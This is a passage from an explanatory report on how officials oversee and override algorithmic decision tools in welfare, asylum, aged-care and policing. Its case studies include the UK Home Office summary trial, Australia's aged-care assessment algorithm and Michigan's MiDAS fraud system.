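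Specialists checked every summary before the officials saw any, and removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Quality reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups, but the officials had never worked with the summaries the specialists had removed. If the Home Office drops the check in everyday use, officials will get faulty summaries too. If it keeps the check, it has to subtract the specialists' time from the time saved. A check of 15 minutes per summary, for example, would reduce the saving from 23 minutes to 8.

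None of the officials interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence that it hadn't, because people who have overlooked something usually don't know it.

In April 2026 the minister Alex Norris told parliament in a written answer that officials must read all the evidence in a case (*Asylum*, 2026, as copied on the website Parallel Parliament). According to another answer on the site, also titled *Asylum*, the Home Office had not yet put the summary tool into operation.

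### Errors that a summary hides

A summary makes some errors easier to notice and others nearly impossible to detect. In an invented interview, a woman says: "I think they arrested me in March or April. My uncle paid and they let me go. Two weeks later a policeman came to my brother's shop and asked where I was."

| Fault in the summary | Example | How an official could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | "Arrested in May" | Follow a reference to the transcript |
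| Lost uncertainty | "Arrested in March" | Follow a reference to the transcript |
| Omission | No mention of the policeman's visit | Read the whole transcript |

If her lawyer's letter says the arrest was in March, an official who reads the wrong month, May, in the summary might think she has contradicted herself and stop believing her. Leaving out the policeman's visit is probably worse, because the visit is her best evidence that she is still in danger. The summary reads well without it, so the official might not notice that anything is missing.

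References to the transcript would help with the first two faults, but not with information that the summary leaves out. The tool's designers left references out of the trial to keep it technically simple, and some officials said that they saved little time as a result. Officials can use references and still save time. The Home Office also tested a search tool for information about applicants' home countries. It gave references and required officials to open the full document, and they still saved 37 minutes per case.

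The applicant is the person most likely to notice an omission. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British information service on immigration law, the Home Office doesn't show asylum seekers the summary or tell them that it is using AI. Sending them the summary would take time and often require a translation, but they could correct it before anyone relied on it.

Nobody outside the Home Office knows which applicants received the faulty summaries. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, points out that the ministry hasn't published how the 9 percent of summaries that were faulty were distributed by nationality, language or complexity. An overall error rate of 9 percent could mean, for example, 3 percent in simple cases and 30 percent in complicated ones.

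*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian study, found an increase of this kind. The researchers worked with a child-welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed under its supervision for so long. They had a language model summarise each note in a family's file, then judge from the summary whether the family or its caseworker was working on an agreed step, such as learning to control anger. One researcher labelled 6,031 notes from 100 families by hand for comparison.

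Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce), was 0.60 for cases of up to 145 days but 0.40 for those of 233 to 387 days. The model wrongly marked 27 percent of the irrelevant notes as relevant in the shorter cases and 47 percent in the longer ones. A supervisor who relied on these labels could easily think that a family was working through its plan when its caseworker was dealing with a new crisis.

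Some of the errors had technical causes. The model didn't recognise a hospital's abbreviation as a sign of mental-health treatment, and it couldn't tell which parent had done something because the researchers had removed all names. It was also a small model, Llama 3.1, which the researchers chose because it could run on their own computers without sending sensitive files elsewhere. Much stronger models exist now and would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

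A stronger model wouldn't settle all the doubtful cases. One family's plan was to work with a professional mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between the parents herself. The researchers asked colleagues at the agency whether this counted as work on the plan, and they saw arguments on both sides. If the screen displays only "relevant" or "not relevant", the official won't know that the classification was in doubt.

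### Before or after the official's own judgment

Software can display its output as soon as Anna opens a file or only after she has entered her own decision. Showing it at once is faster and can direct her attention to something useful, as the score did for the Colorado teams. But she may then read the file looking for reasons to agree, which is one way automation bias can arise. Likewise, an official who reads a summary first may skim the transcript for the points she already knows.

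An official who decides before seeing the software's answer has her own opinion to compare with it, but she also has more work to do. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, twelve students and researchers from computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises, each with 41 student answers. Most began by grading the answers themselves and comparing the results. They found this frustrating and inefficient because they still had to read and assess everything before making the comparison. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it when the software is right.

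An office can limit the extra time this takes by hiding the output in only some cases. If Anna handles 15 files a day and a decision without the software takes her ten minutes longer, doing this for one file in ten adds about 15 minutes to her day. She should still see the output after she decides, so that she can report it if the software's reason makes no sense. Caseworkers at the Dutch benefits office couldn't do this.

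For refusals, a simpler arrangement requires no second decision. The screen can show the applicant's own statement and the dates of the documents first, with the software's result below them. Anna would then read about the bankrupt customer before she read the word "refused".

### Confidence shown or hidden

Many systems can attach a confidence figure to each output. The figure is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the outputs marked "90 percent confident" are correct. The workshop participants wanted such figures so that they could start with the outputs with the lowest confidence, which one participant described as "where they need me most".

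Checking only the outputs that a system is less confident in is a sensible way to use limited time, but it misses many errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs. It is highly confident in 900, of which 97 percent are correct, and less confident in the other 100, of which 70 percent are correct. The first group then contains 27 errors and the second contains 30. Each output in the second group is ten times as likely to be wrong, but an official who checks only that group will miss 27 of the 57 errors.

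A confidence figure also reflects only the data the software has. In Allegheny, the model would have calculated its confidence from the same false zeros as its score. The software in Anna's office could correctly have displayed "100 percent", because the painter's income last year was certainly above the limit. A high figure would probably have made Anna less likely to trust what the painter had told her.

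It may be better to show how often the system has been wrong about a type of case, such as "wrong in 12 of the last 100 refusals of self-employed applicants". Anna would then know when to be suspicious, without being led to think that the software had looked into this particular painter's affairs. The agency needs checked cases to calculate this error rate, which is misleading if those cases come only from people who appealed.

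### Screens for people who check AI all day

The workshop participants also designed their own screens on paper. Some removed the "accept" button for individual answers because it tempted them to grade every answer again. One group separated finding errors from correcting them, and every group wanted to sort or filter the answers, for example to find students who had barely failed. These ideas came from a short exercise, and nobody tested whether they helped people find more errors. Removing the button suits grading better than welfare, where an official may have to take responsibility for each refusal.

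In a longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight tutors of a university statistics course who checked AI as part of their job. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to comment on at least five of its conversations a week. After two months, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that the tutors could see their work have an effect.

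The tutors liked the filter and the sharing best. Before the change, they had called the work boring and tiring. The filter let them choose more interesting conversations, though the task remained repetitive. In questionnaires, seven of the eight reported feeling more competent afterwards. It still bothered them that they rarely found out whether their comments made any difference, since the researchers had used the comments to change the assistant only once. The study was small, gave the tutors only about three weeks with the new interface, and measured their experience of the work rather than the number of errors they found.

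Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because people who learn a subject from a system gradually lose the independent judgment they need to check its answers. The same could happen to new caseworkers who learn the benefit rules from the software's refusals.

The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, about how the assistant should behave. They asked for a common standard, which no filter or button could provide. In Anna's office, a better screen could show that she and a colleague treat the loss of a large customer differently, but someone with authority over the income rule would have to decide which of them is right.

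## Deciding whether an operator may change a result

Even if Anna's office gave her a screen that showed exactly why the software refused the painter, she would still have only her two buttons. To help him, she would need a third button, and someone above her would have to decide what it does.

If Anna could press a button to replace any result with her own, she could solve the painter's problem. Her manager might still worry about giving her that power, because the Boston housing staff used their control over individual files to defeat an integration plan. An agency can choose from several rules that fall between banning all changes and allowing any change, and it can combine them.

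| Rule for overrides | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | Same answers on the form, same result | Officials have to confirm errors they have noticed |
| One direction only | Guards against the worse mistake | The other mistake piles up |
| Written reasons required | Other people can check the change | Accepting the output becomes the easy way out |
| A senior must approve | Adds a second opinion | Takes time, and the senior hasn't met the applicant |
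| Limited number | Caps the cost | Runs out when the software is at its worst |
| Free | Officials can correct whatever they notice | Results depend on who handles the file |

### Raising a result but never lowering it

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to assess the danger that a man who has abused a current or former partner will attack her again. An officer answers a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how closely the police protect the woman. When the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, examined the tool in 2022, officers could raise the level but not lower it. They left it unchanged in about 95 percent of cases. Spain introduced a second version of VioGén in 2025, so these details may have changed.

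The reasoning behind such a rule is that a rating that is too high wastes some police time, but a woman may die if it is too low. In an invented example, software rates 1,000 cases, 60 of them too low and 60 too high. Officers notice half of the errors they are allowed to correct. They also mistakenly raise 20 correct ratings and, if the rule permits it, lower another 20.

| Rule | Rated too low | Rated too high | All errors |
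|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Upward only | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Both directions | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The upward-only rule leaves the fewest women with too little protection, even though officers make fewer errors overall when they can both raise and lower the level. If the police have a fixed number of patrols, though, the 80 cases rated too high take up patrol time that women in greater danger need, which removes some of the rule's benefit.

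Anna's office could adopt the same rule by letting her turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse. This would suit a rent benefit that everyone below the limit can claim. It would work less well when the money is fixed, because every approval leaves less for someone else.

### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about it in 2024. According to press reports on these documents, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one with a click. The Home Office said officials reviewed every recommendation on its merits.

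Asking officials for a written reason when they change a result is sensible because it lets colleagues check the change and developers learn from it. But it also means that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. Suppose an official has 60 recommendations to review in an eight-hour day, or eight minutes for each, and explaining a rejection takes another eight minutes. If she rejects ten, she spends 80 minutes writing explanations and reviews ten fewer cases. She can catch up by accepting doubtful recommendations, since accepting them requires no explanation.

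An agency can make the effort of accepting and changing a result more equal without doubling the paperwork. It could replace the essay required for a change with a short list of reasons, such as "circumstances have changed" or "wrong person", and a line for details. It could also ask officials to explain a random tenth of acceptances, which would give them some reason to read the file before agreeing.

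### Asking a superior

The Dutch food inspectors needed a supervisor's approval to override the software's result, and so did Allegheny's call workers when they saw a "mandatory screen-in" label. Allegheny still left about a third of the families with that label uninvestigated, so requiring approval doesn't necessarily prevent overrides, at least if a supervisor is close by and answers quickly.

The weakness of this rule is that the senior official usually knows less about the person. Anna has spoken to the painter, but her manager would see only the file and perhaps two lines from her. The manager may accept the software's result because the software at least has a figure from the tax authority.

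It also matters which result applies while approval is pending. If approval takes three weeks and the refusal stands until then, the painter may lose his flat before anyone reads Anna's note. If her decision takes effect at once and lapses only if the manager rejects it, he can pay his rent. The office then risks wrongly paying three weeks of benefit, which is usually a small loss.

### Discretion as a limited budget

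A manager who trusts her staff but worries about the cost of overrides can give each of them a fixed number, or a budget of discretion. If Anna, one of the staff, has three overrides a month and knows all her cases in advance, the best she can do is correct the three most harmful errors. Nobody has to write a rule that defines a hard case, because Anna has to choose which cases matter most to stay within her budget.

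Evidence from American homelessness services suggests that caseworkers can choose well. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2024) uses data from a period when no formula determined which kind of help each household got. Simple rules could reproduce many of the caseworkers' decisions, and the researchers treated the rest as discretion. Caseworkers mostly made these exceptions for households that seemed less vulnerable. When they gave such a household more intensive help than the rules predicted, the researchers estimate that it benefited more than a randomly chosen household would have. Households that got less help than predicted showed no matching loss. These findings rely on statistical estimates of what would have happened otherwise, and the caseworkers had no quota, but they suggest that exceptions are not mere favouritism.

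A real quota is harder to use because cases arrive one at a time. Suppose Anna has one override left this month and expects two more wrong refusals. Half of such errors cost the applicant €200, and the other half cost €1,000. The first turns out to be a €200 error. If she keeps the override for the second, she can expect to recover 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,000 = €600 instead of €200. She therefore confirms the first refusal, although she knows it is wrong. The same applicant might have received the money at the end of the month if Anna had still had an unused override.

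A quota on overrides also prevents corrections when they are most needed. An office that allows 20 overrides a month may manage well for years, until a database fault like Allegheny's produces 200 wrong results in a week. It would be better to let staff keep correcting errors after the twentieth override, but require someone to find out at once why there were so many.

The budget can be a sum of money instead of a number of cases. Anna's office might set aside 2 percent of its funds for exceptions, which would protect the rest and let her correct many small errors or a few large ones. Nobody seems to have given this option much thought in Australia, where the government banned almost all overrides of home-care funding, partly because the money was limited.

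### How Australian assessors lost their override

Since 1 November 2025, older Australians who need help at home have applied to a programme called Support at Home. An assessor visits or phones them and enters their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which includes questionnaires on matters such as mobility and memory. An algorithm then assigns a level that determines their funding. A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision, but neither the assessor nor the delegate may change the level.

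The tool's developers began work on a prototype in 2020 and tried it in 2022 with actors playing older people, according to *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's report on a Senate hearing. Assessors could still override the result during these trials.

A larger trial followed in April 2023. Over three months, assessors completed 22,002 real assessments, which gave the department the data to build its classification system. The department then hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. The review appears in *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law.

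Taylor Fry judged the data mainly for a system that, in 2024–25, would "operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly". The consultants said it was prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it affect anyone's funding. They didn't examine the model itself, and their scope explicitly excluded whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. They noticed that assessors rarely completed the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these tests were.

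In the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government nevertheless decided to remove the override, officials told the Senate. Some assessors apparently didn't know this for a long time. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department's early guidance had promised them an override. The manual for 1 November 2025 then limited the override to residential care and short-term care, such as help at the end of life. Assessors were not to use it to change an ongoing level of home support, for instance from 3 to 4.

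The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's documents suggest that the software itself still let assessors override a level, and that the system would prompt them for a reason. The department planned to monitor these overrides and raise any improper ones with the assessor's employer as part of managing the employer's contract. The option to override is of little use to an assessor who disagrees with a result if using it will get her employer into trouble.

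The documents also contain prepared answers to assessors' questions. One question was how the department knew the algorithm would give the right result now that it was removing clinical judgment. The answer began with the fact that the algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments. But Taylor Fry had judged that data without considering whether human judgment could be removed.

### The department's case

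The department had good reasons to want less discretion. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs got "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 percent of home-care packages at the highest level, but up to 60 percent in some parts of the country. Recipients had also accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh saw as evidence that some had received more than they needed.

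Assessors' habits probably explain at least part of the gap between 25 and 60 percent, because the difference in health between regions would have to be remarkable to explain it. But the figures don't prove that assessors were inconsistent. One region may have more people with severe disabilities than another, and some recipients may have left money unspent because they couldn't find a carer.

The limited budget makes this inconsistency more serious. Suppose a region has A$2 million a year, enough for 100 people at A$20,000 each. If assessors raise 20 of them to A$30,000, they use an extra A$200,000 that would have funded places for ten people who are still waiting. The assessor meets the woman she is assessing but not those ten people. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing place, according to *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission by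 the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged-care system.

Assessors would probably also use an override mostly to increase awards. An assessor who has just spent three hours in someone's home will rarely conclude that the algorithm was too generous and take money away. Although the rules would allow changes in both directions, the override would in practice work like VioGén's upward-only rule, and the department would have no extra funds to pay for the increases. Families who know how to argue would presumably benefit most.

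The aged-care minister, Sam Rae, claimed that a bill to restore the override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and lengthen waiting times by about five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports both claims and calls them unsubstantiated. The government plans to have 420,000 places by mid-2027 and spends about A$30,000 a year on a person at home. On a rough calculation, a cost of A$6 billion in one year would come to about A$14,300 per place, so assessors would have to raise average funding by almost half. Spread over four years, it would be about A$3,600 per place per year, a 12 percent increase. That is conceivable, but it would still mean that assessors often disagreed with the algorithm and nearly always thought its result too low.

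### The assessors' case

An algorithm that treats everyone consistently can still repeatedly misjudge one kind of person. The Inspector-General of Aged Care thinks the IAT gives too much weight to physical abilities at the start of its calculation and factors in memory and judgment only later. It may therefore class a man with dementia as independent because he can physically wash and dress himself, even though he might scald himself if nobody watches him. The IAT's other algorithm, which ranks people by urgency, has had a similar problem. Liao reports that on 3 June 2026 the government announced a special route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to detect how fast they were getting worse.

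An assessor can describe the man with dementia in a text box, but the algorithm doesn't use it. Julia Atkinson, another senior official, told the Senate that using this text was "not practical", though it helped assessors write a support plan afterwards. The assessor can propose in the plan that someone be there when he showers, but this doesn't add the money to pay for it.

Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she couldn't change anything. Atkinson replied that the delegate decides "to run the algorithm" and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately. This check matters because a wrong answer can cost someone thousands of dollars. However, while the delegate has control over the answers, she can't change the result the algorithm produces from them.

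The Inspector-General also points out that Australia trusts clinicians to decide who needs help in other public programmes, such as Medicare's care for chronic diseases. And a low level may cost the government more, since it spends about A$123,000 a year on a person in residential care. If ten people at home cost A$30,000 each, and one of them moves into residential care because the help isn't enough, the ten then cost 9 × 30,000 + 123,000 = A$393,000. Keeping all ten at home with an extra A$10,000 each would cost A$400,000, which is almost the same. The government would recover the extra money only if it kept roughly one person in ten out of residential care. Nobody has shown that an override would do this, but the calculation weakens the argument that the budget rules out any generosity.

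The critics' evidence has gaps as well. The Inspector-General's account of wrong results rests on media reports and on what people told her office. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* warns that the IAT combines 11 clinical tools whose errors add up. That can happen, but errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out. The article's stronger point is that no studies show how well the results predict which services people later use or how they fare.

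Most of this dispute depends on whether assessors who disagree with the algorithm agree with each other, which neither side has established. If two assessors who meet the same person independently choose level 6 where the algorithm chose 4, the algorithm is probably missing something. If one chooses 3 and the other 7, the department is right to fear an override. The department could find out by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen, without changing anyone's funding, and by sending two assessors to each of a few hundred people. At the Senate hearing, its officials couldn't even say how often delegates had challenged a result.

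### What happened to people who asked for a review

People can ask the department to reconsider their level within 28 days. Liao writes that the department received 989 review requests from November 2025 to early June 2026 and had finalised 606 of them. It received 170 in the whole of 2024–25.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
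| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

How well the IAT appears to perform depends on which requests are counted. The department changed 22 percent of the finalised decisions, but 59 percent of the 224 in which it either confirmed or changed the decision. An earlier figure given to the Senate was lower, at 13 percent (24 changes among 181 finalised reviews).

These percentages don't measure how often the IAT is wrong, because the people who ask for a review aren't typical. Reviewers also presumably have to follow the same rules as the delegate. If so, a reviewer can correct an answer on the form but has to confirm a level that follows correctly from accurate answers, even if that level makes no clinical sense.

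### Correcting the form and asking the top official

Until the end of June 2026, assessors couldn't correct the form after finalising it. A delegate who found an error after the decision had to request a correction within 42 days. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a new function, planned for 29 June, that lets a delegate return an assessment to the assessor before deciding. The assessor amends the answers, the algorithm runs again, and the delegate sees the old and new results side by side.

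Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the IAT, called this "a potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies". That seems a little harsh, because some errors do come from filling in the form incorrectly, though the function helps only with those.

| Why the level is wrong | Does editing the form help? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor ticked the wrong box | Yes | Editing |
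| The man hid his falls, and his daughter phoned later | Yes, if the form asks about falls | Editing |
| The important fact fits only in a text box | No | An override, or a new question |
| The algorithm gives dementia too little weight | No | An override, or a better algorithm |

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill by the opposition senator Anne Ruston that would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result on clinical grounds. Only the governing Labor party voted against it. The bill would also require decision letters to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to a new assessment if they thought the algorithm was wrong. It still needed approval from the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

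On the same morning, Rae promised a different solution, which would let delegates pass difficult cases to the head of the department, who could decide freely. Rae expected this to affect only a "small number of people for whom the tool doesn't neatly capture their needs".

Sending all exceptions to one place lets the same few people treat similar cases alike and monitor the total cost. But the head of a department won't read the files personally. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they escalated just 1 percent, the department would receive about 2,000 cases a year, or eight every working day. Its staff would decide them without having met the applicants, and the department also has to stay within its budget. The Inspector-General of Aged Care thought the plan fell "well short" of a human override and wanted assessors to have one by 31 December 2026. The Older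 Persons Advocacy Network called the plan "a sensible approach" but wanted to know how people could appeal.

### What the Ombudsman tested

The Commonwealth Ombudsman had begun investigating in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted at the time that the office was examining complaints about the system, not the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight essential.

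The report came out on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises its main finding, that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and the public couldn't find out how assessment answers led to a level. The department had also not followed two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, on explaining automated decisions and on having a body to audit them.

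The department defended itself by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to improve the algorithm. The Ombudsman's office replied that these trials concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But the office had not tested whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or established how often people got a wrong one. Its report is therefore strong evidence that officials lacked the power to correct errors, but it does not show how many errors there were.

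An assessor can't dispute a calculation she doesn't know. In an internal email from October 2025, an official insisted that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. The official also wrote that the law set out the first two layers of the calculation but left out the equations in the third, which adjust for complications in a person's life. The Ombudsman's office, however, said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. On 6 October 2026 the department published more about the algorithm, but it wasn't clear whether outsiders could use this to reproduce a result.

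The Ombudsman's office recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The clinical test is workable, but the best-interests test would be hard to apply because more funding is in almost everyone's interests. A delegate who took it literally could raise nearly every level, as the department fears. A narrower test might require a specific need that the form doesn't capture, such as supervision for a man with dementia, and limit the increase to the cost of meeting that need.

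The department only "noted" the recommendation. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and the government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that a Senate committee also recommended in November 2026 that clinicians be able to override the algorithm. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a short commentary on the committee's interim report, makes a fair point about both recommendations: an override doesn't repair the software that made it necessary. If the algorithm underestimates dementia, assessors would have to notice and correct the same error thousands of times, and some would miss it.

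### Discretion through the form

Officials who can't change a result can often change its inputs. Lipsky describes hospital doctors who did this on paper, listing patients as awaiting admission so that they could treat them.

Saxena and colleagues did ethnographic research at a child-welfare agency in Milwaukee, where caseworkers rated children on an assessment called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). The assessment was meant to identify what help a child needed, but the agency also used the ratings to calculate payments to foster parents. Caseworkers learned which answers raised the payment, and some adjusted their ratings to get the amount they thought a family should have. They may well have been right about the money, since a foster family that can't cope may give the child up. But anyone who later relied on the form would have been misled about how the child was doing.

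The IAT could easily lead assessors to do the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man with dementia scores 38 points and the next level begins at 40. His assessor thinks he needs the higher level because someone has to watch him in the shower. If she changes "showers without help" to "cannot shower alone", he gains two points and gets the money. The new answer is arguably true, since he can't shower alone safely. The department tells assessors to use their clinical judgment when they fill in the form, so nobody can draw a sharp line between judging an answer and steering the result.

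The editing function might make it easier to steer the result, because it shows the delegate the level before and after each change. In June 2026 the department also began giving assessors more information about how their answers affect the level. Both measures help honest officials find mistakes, but people can also learn from them which answers matter. There is no published evidence that assessors have started adjusting their answers for this reason, although they have an obvious incentive to do so.

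Adjusting the answers on a form to get the right result can help one person, but it is a poor substitute for an override. The man's carers may read that he can't wash himself and start washing him, so that he loses an ability he still had. His neighbour, whose assessor fills in the form strictly, gets less money for the same condition, which is the inequality that the department wanted to end. If developers use the altered answers to improve the next version, they will train the algorithm on false information about the man. Its designers won't learn that it underestimates dementia, because the records show that it gave him the right level.

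An agency that bans overrides should therefore at least let officials disagree openly. The form could have a field for the level the assessor considers right and her reason, even if the algorithm's level still applies. Her answers about the man's abilities could then stay accurate, and the department would find out for which kinds of people the algorithm sets the wrong level. Assessors will fill in this field only if somebody reads it and their comments occasionally lead to changes.

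The agency can also look for signs of steering in its own records. It should keep the original answer whenever someone edits a form, and note whether the edit changed the level. It can also check whether scores cluster just above a threshold. If 300 people score 38 or 39 points and 900 score 40 or 41, assessors are probably raising scores to reach the threshold. Before disciplining them, the agency should look at whose scores they raised. If most of those people have dementia, the main problem is probably how the algorithm scores dementia.

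## Setting workloads, targets and blame

Suppose Anna's office gives her a third button, which lets her change a refusal to an approval if she enters a reason. She has fourteen more files to close before five o'clock. To help the painter, she has to call the tax authority, ask about the bankrupt customer and write down why she disagrees with the software. If her manager planned the afternoon assuming she would press "confirm", using the new button will put her behind schedule.

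### Seven minutes a case

Some agencies set their staffing by the time they expect new software to save. For example, if officials used to spend 20 minutes on each case, the project's business case might assume that they can check a result prepared by the software in 7 minutes. On that assumption, someone who works 420 minutes a day can handle 60 cases instead of 21, so the office cuts its staff to match.

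If an official disagrees with the software in 6 of her 60 cases one day, and each disagreement takes the old 20 minutes, those 6 cases use 120 of her 420 minutes. That leaves 300 minutes for the other 54 cases, or about 5.6 minutes each. With d disagreements, each remaining case gets (420 − 20d) / (60 − d) minutes.

| Disagreements | Minutes for each other case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 5.6 |
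| 12 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 0 |

Every error she finds leaves her less time to find the next one. If a fault like the one in Allegheny County's database suddenly produces many wrong results, she will have the least time per case when she most needs it. In practice she would stop looking for errors long before she reached 21 disagreements. Her manager might then conclude from how rarely she disagrees that the software is accurate and that 7 minutes was generous.

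If she instead insisted on 7 minutes for every ordinary case, she would finish about 48 and leave 12 for the next day. Her manager would ask about those 12, but nobody would ask about an error she didn't notice.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software used 24 pieces of data. Eight came from the person's registration, including age, gender and disability. For the other 16, a clerk interviewed the person and picked answers from a list, such as one of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. About two thirds of people ended up in the second profile, which received the most help. Roughly 30 percent were in the third, meant for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to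 offer them.

Clerks had the final say, but early statistics indicate that they changed the computer's profile in just under 1 percent of cases. Later research found a higher rate, though still below 4 percent. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the profiles in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Researchers have suggested that clerks also made few changes because they believed the computer was objective.

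In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. This makes it hard to believe that clerks rarely overrode the software because its profiles were right, though a low override rate alone doesn't prove that they gave in to it.

Any belief in the computer's objectivity was also misplaced, because the labour ministry had adjusted the scoring formula, aiming to put 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70 and 15 percent. The ministry chose the targets for practical and financial reasons, but it never tested whether the formula measured anyone's chances of finding work. A clerk who moved someone to a better profile was therefore working against a spending plan that she may not have known about.

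Some Polish job centres treated the computer's profile as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment. They all had the same software, so automation bias probably does not fully explain the difference. *How Context Matters*, a study of the system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how well frontline staff could oversee it. Training clerks to distrust the computer would have done little to change their workload or how they were supervised.

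Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling scheme ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The ruling didn't depend on whether clerks could change a profile in practice. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

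### Michigan cut its staff first

Associated Press' *Michigan agency defends handling of unemployment fraud* (2013) reports that Michigan's unemployment agency went from 1,200 employees to 800 in October 2012, a year before its new software started. Twenty of those who left had mainly attended hearings, and officials were reportedly told to attend only fraud hearings involving at least $15,000. Even before the staff left, the agency had answered fewer than a tenth of more than a million calls that August, according to a newspaper report cited by Michigan Public (2012).

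It isn't clear how far the software caused the layoffs. DeSantis (2013), in *Employers*, attributes them to budget cuts, and the agency did owe the federal government billions of dollars after the recession. But eliminating more than 400 jobs was also one of the software project's aims. When the system, MiDAS, went into use in October 2013, the agency had far fewer people to check its results. Dedyaev uses MiDAS as an example of how hard automation is to reverse.

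MiDAS made much the same mistake as Robodebt, spreading a person's quarterly income evenly over 13 weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder described how the system worked in her partial dissent in the Sixth Circuit's federal appeal ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

When this produced an apparent overpayment, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire that didn't contain the word "fraud". One question asked whether she had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored a "no". Another asked why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, and the list of answers didn't include that she was in fact entitled to them. If she ticked "I needed the money" or her reply didn't arrive within ten days, MiDAS automatically found her guilty of fraud. She could leave the automatic process only by choosing "Other".

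The agency demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of four times their value. In Batchelder's example, someone who had received $400 four years earlier would owe $3,232. Because MiDAS searched six years of records, many letters went to old addresses. People who received a letter could call the number on it, but auditors found that the agency left more than 90 percent of those calls unanswered.

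The state later reviewed these findings in stages (Associated Press, 2017; Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017; MIRS News Service, *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, 2017).

| Who made the fraud finding | Stage of the review | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
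| MiDAS alone | First count | 22,427 | 93% |
| MiDAS alone | Final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | Count in May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |

The 93 percent figure became famous, although Batchelder notes that people have since questioned it. An overturned finding also doesn't prove the claimant was honest. When a finding relied on averaged wages, the agency overturned it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. But the agency should have had this evidence before it accused anyone of fraud.

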